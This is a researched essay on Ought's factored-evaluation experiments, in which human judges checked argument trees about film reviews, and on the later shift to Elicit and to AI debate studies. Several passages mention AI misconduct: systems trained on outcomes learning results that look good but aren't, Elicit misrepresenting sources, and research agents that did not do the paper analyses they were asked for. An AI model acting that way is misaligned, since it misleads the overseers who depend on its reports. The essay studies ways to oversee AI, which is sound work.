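For each trial, Ought picked a Roger Ebert film review at random. One of its employees, acting as the expert, read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. In both cases, the expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to rebut particular steps.

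Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims linked the quotes to the root claim. Some judges rated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotes, and other judges rated how likely the root claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true.

Judges gave each step a probability from 0% to 100%. For most steps they could read at most 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttals, while a review might be 5,000 characters long.

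Ought accepted a root claim only if every step in its tree looked valid. This rule helps catch a bad step hidden among several good ones, but it also rejects a true claim supported by two independent reasons if either reason looks doubtful.

Ought made 51 trees and said it had analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps.

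### Results

At depth 0, where the judges saw no evidence, their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. General knowledge about films therefore wasn't enough to tell which claims were true.

Ought used three standard measures of how well the judges did with evidence. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. Accuracy is the share of all claims that the method classifies correctly. Ought cared most about precision because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

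| Depth | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, so its precision was 10/11, or 0.91. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims, a recall of 0.42, and rejected 24 of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was therefore 34/49, or 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have scored 25/49, or 0.51.

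The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, not 49, apparently because Ought included the two trees it left out at depth 2. The comparison between depths is therefore slightly uneven, but two trees are too few to change the overall result.

Recall is low partly because the rule requires every step to pass. If a sound argument has four steps, and each independently has an 80% chance of passing, the whole argument passes 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. With ten steps, it would pass 11% of the time. Larger trees would therefore need more reliable judges at each step, or a less strict rule.

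### Why the result is fragile

Ought had to choose a percentile and a threshold to turn several ratings of a step into one verdict. The percentile determines how much weight the most sceptical judges get. If four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5% and the median is 25%. The rating at the chosen percentile then had to exceed the threshold.

Ought chose both numbers after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the pair that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but found that the set-up had changed too much for it to be useful. Choosing settings after seeing the data can make results look better than they should. At depth 0, judges who knew nothing about the reviews reached perfect precision because the chosen settings let through only two claims, and both happened to be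 true.

Accepting eleven claims with at most one false would have been impressive if Ought had fixed the settings in advance. Someone picking eleven of the 49 claims at random would do that well less than once in 500 tries. But this calculation doesn't apply when a researcher picks the best result from many possible settings, and other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, barely better than rejecting every claim.

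The best settings at depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight ratings per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest rating. A typical tree had about 32 ratings, and a single very low one could get the claim rejected. Each extra judge adds another chance of a low rating, so the outcome also depends on how many people rate each step, which Ought did not keep constant.

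Ought needed such a strict rule because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average rating was above 50%, even when the claim was false. The judges agreed almost unanimously that some of the true claims were true, but they never all recognized a false claim as false. Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors, but noted that using the mean rating would have let more false claims through.

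For factored evaluation, the comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most. At depth 1, each judge sees the evidence for the root claim directly, so the judging isn't split up. Beating chance there shows only that people judge better with quotes than without them. Depth 2 does split up the judging, and it ended with one more true claim and one fewer false claim than depth 1. Ought acknowledged that its results don't show whether the two depths really differ. The depth-2 judges who rated root claims could also read up to 400 characters of subclaims, although some of this was standard wording that added no information.

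Ought didn't think the results applied to a broad range of claims, because the employees who wrote the arguments also wrote the claims, knew what the experiment was for, and had instructions to pick claims that depth-2 trees would support best. It also warned that untrained experts might argue less well for false claims than for true ones. If so, the judges may have been detecting halfhearted arguments, and a malicious expert with something to gain would be harder to catch.

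### What a short quote can't show

To find out why judges went wrong, Ought examined their mistakes under the 25th-percentile setting. It counted 9 false claims that judges accepted and 12 true claims that they rejected, but the precision it published for that setting implies that they accepted 8 false claims.

One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said that the film becomes one about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words may picture teenagers. Anyone who reads the whole review can tell that the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, partly because one of the activists is a college graduate. But the clues were too scattered for the second expert to fit into a 200-character quote.

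Ought described the pattern as one in which the false claim looks more than 60% likely given only the quote, but less than 10% likely given the quote and the full text. The quote is accurate, and the honest expert knows why it misleads but may answer only with other quotes. Ought proposed letting experts rebut with claims, each with its own supporting quotes and rebuttal. An expert could then write that one of the activists has finished college. Judges would have to check that claim too, so the trees would grow.

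Missing evidence was even harder to point out. Another root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Together they sounded convincing, but they left out whether the political statement was what the reviewer wanted people to see. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but could not quote a sentence that would reveal it. Judges overlooked missing evidence in 8 of the 9 trees where they accepted a false claim.

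A related problem, indirect evidence, contributed to 6 of the 12 rejections of true claims. For example, a critic may convey that a film is good through a paragraph about its heroine's miserable day, in which someone spoils the plot of her new book, without ever praising the film or writing a single sentence that proves the claim.

Some of the 21 mistakes may not have been the judges' fault, because the expert's answer was itself in doubt in 8 of them. Ought found that 3 claims the expert had marked false weren't necessarily false, and that the truth of 5 marked true was ambiguous. Ought suggested having several people review each claim before anyone builds a tree for it, or starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

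### From human judges to language models

Ought described the January experiment as a foundation for further ones. It hoped to show that accuracy improves with depth, and eventually to have judges evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Ought published no such experiment. *Updates*, Ought's list of its reports, includes no later ones on experiments with human judges.

In February 2020, when it announced $3.8 million in donations, Ought still described its work as "mostly with human experts". But in a later post about its new software, Ought wrote that it had wrapped up the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the January report came out.

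The new software was Elicit, which Ought presented in November 2020 as a tool for judgmental forecasting. Judgmental forecasting means predicting things for which there is too little data to train a statistical model, such as the outcome of a court case. Users broke a question into parts, attached probabilities and notes to them, and saw what their beliefs implied. Ought planned to have language models suggest the parts, and eventually the whole breakdown.

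Ought saw forecasting as a test of the same problem it had been studying. It thought that imitation alone probably wouldn't take language models far beyond human ability, and that reinforcement learning needs fast feedback, which long-term forecasts don't provide. Ten months after the January report, Ought wrote that developers would likely need "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate" to do better.

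In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Jungwon Byun, who co-founded Elicit with Stuhlmüller, recalled that Ought decided to build a product at the start of 2021. The product, Elicit, became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), part of a post called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, explains the thinking behind this version. Developers can train a whole system on how good its final results look, or they can build it from steps that people understand and supervise each step. For example, someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements might clarify the question, search for papers, discard those with serious flaws and summarise the rest. Ought wrote that the fundamental problem for the step-by-step approach is reducing a long task to short steps that make sense on their own, and identified this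 problem with factored cognition.

Ought gave two reasons for supervising the process. First, developers can't wait thirty years to find out whether a forecast was right before using it as training data. Second, a system trained on results may learn to produce results that look good but aren't, a concern that resembles Dai's earlier worry about flaws in the judge. Ought also acknowledged strong pressure toward training whole systems end to end, because doing so can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones.

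Elicit's steps produce the answer, so its approach is closer to factored generation than to factored evaluation. It also fits poorly with one of the reasons for the 2019 switch, which was that Ought wanted to use end-to-end systems as they were and focus on judging their answers.

Stuhlmüller nevertheless called Elicit the "natural continuation" of the work with human participants, now that language models could do the steps, though not yet reliably. In a comment on Elicit, he wrote that the team had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which he considered unacceptable. The remedies he listed included debate and splitting the task of checking a claim into the ways it could be wrong, so factored evaluation again had a possible role in checking generated answers.

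By June 2026, Stuhlmüller still saw the choice between checking outputs and checking the process as open. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, he described asking several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers and then asking how many they had analysed. Some replied that they hadn't done what he asked. Elicit addresses this with a small programming language. An AI agent uses it to write out a procedure, such as screening every paper and then extracting data from each, and ordinary software makes sure every step runs.

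### Wei Dai's question

Evans (2020) shared the January results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI alignment discussion takes place. About three years later, Wei Dai left the only comment. He asked whether this was the final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive and Ought had talked about doing more experiments. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment approaches that rely on factored cognition.

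Nobody answered under the post, and Ought's staff do not appear to have published a reply or a retrospective on the experiment elsewhere, though their other statements partly explain what happened. Ought wrote in 2020 that human work was too expensive to provide good reasoning on a large scale. In the 2024 interview, Byun said that research has an effect only if someone else builds it into a product, whereas a product helps people directly. She described how people had stood in for AI systems in the experiments, but not how well the judges had done. Stuhlmüller said in the same interview that Ought could have used models in the experiments from the start if suitable ones had existed.

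Better language models explain what Ought did next more easily than why it stopped the experiments, which ended months before OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model that could do much of this work. The disappointing results may have influenced the decision to stop, but no one at Ought has said so. The decision is therefore weak evidence that factored evaluation doesn't work, especially since Ought went on to build a product around splitting up tasks.

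### Later tests with AI debaters

Other researchers have since tested weak judges with AI systems doing the arguing. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and in others a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Each judge followed a whole debate, so the study tests whether having an opponent helps, but not whether splitting up the judging does.

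*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used an AI judge. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. Adding a critic raised the judge's score, which combines precision and recall, by about 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made almost no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In one failure, the critic correctly noted that a program broke when a number was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection, citing a safeguard that wasn't in the code.

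These judges could see the full problem and solution, and the researchers could verify the answers automatically. Ought's judges saw only fragments of a review, and one expert's opinion served as the correct answer.
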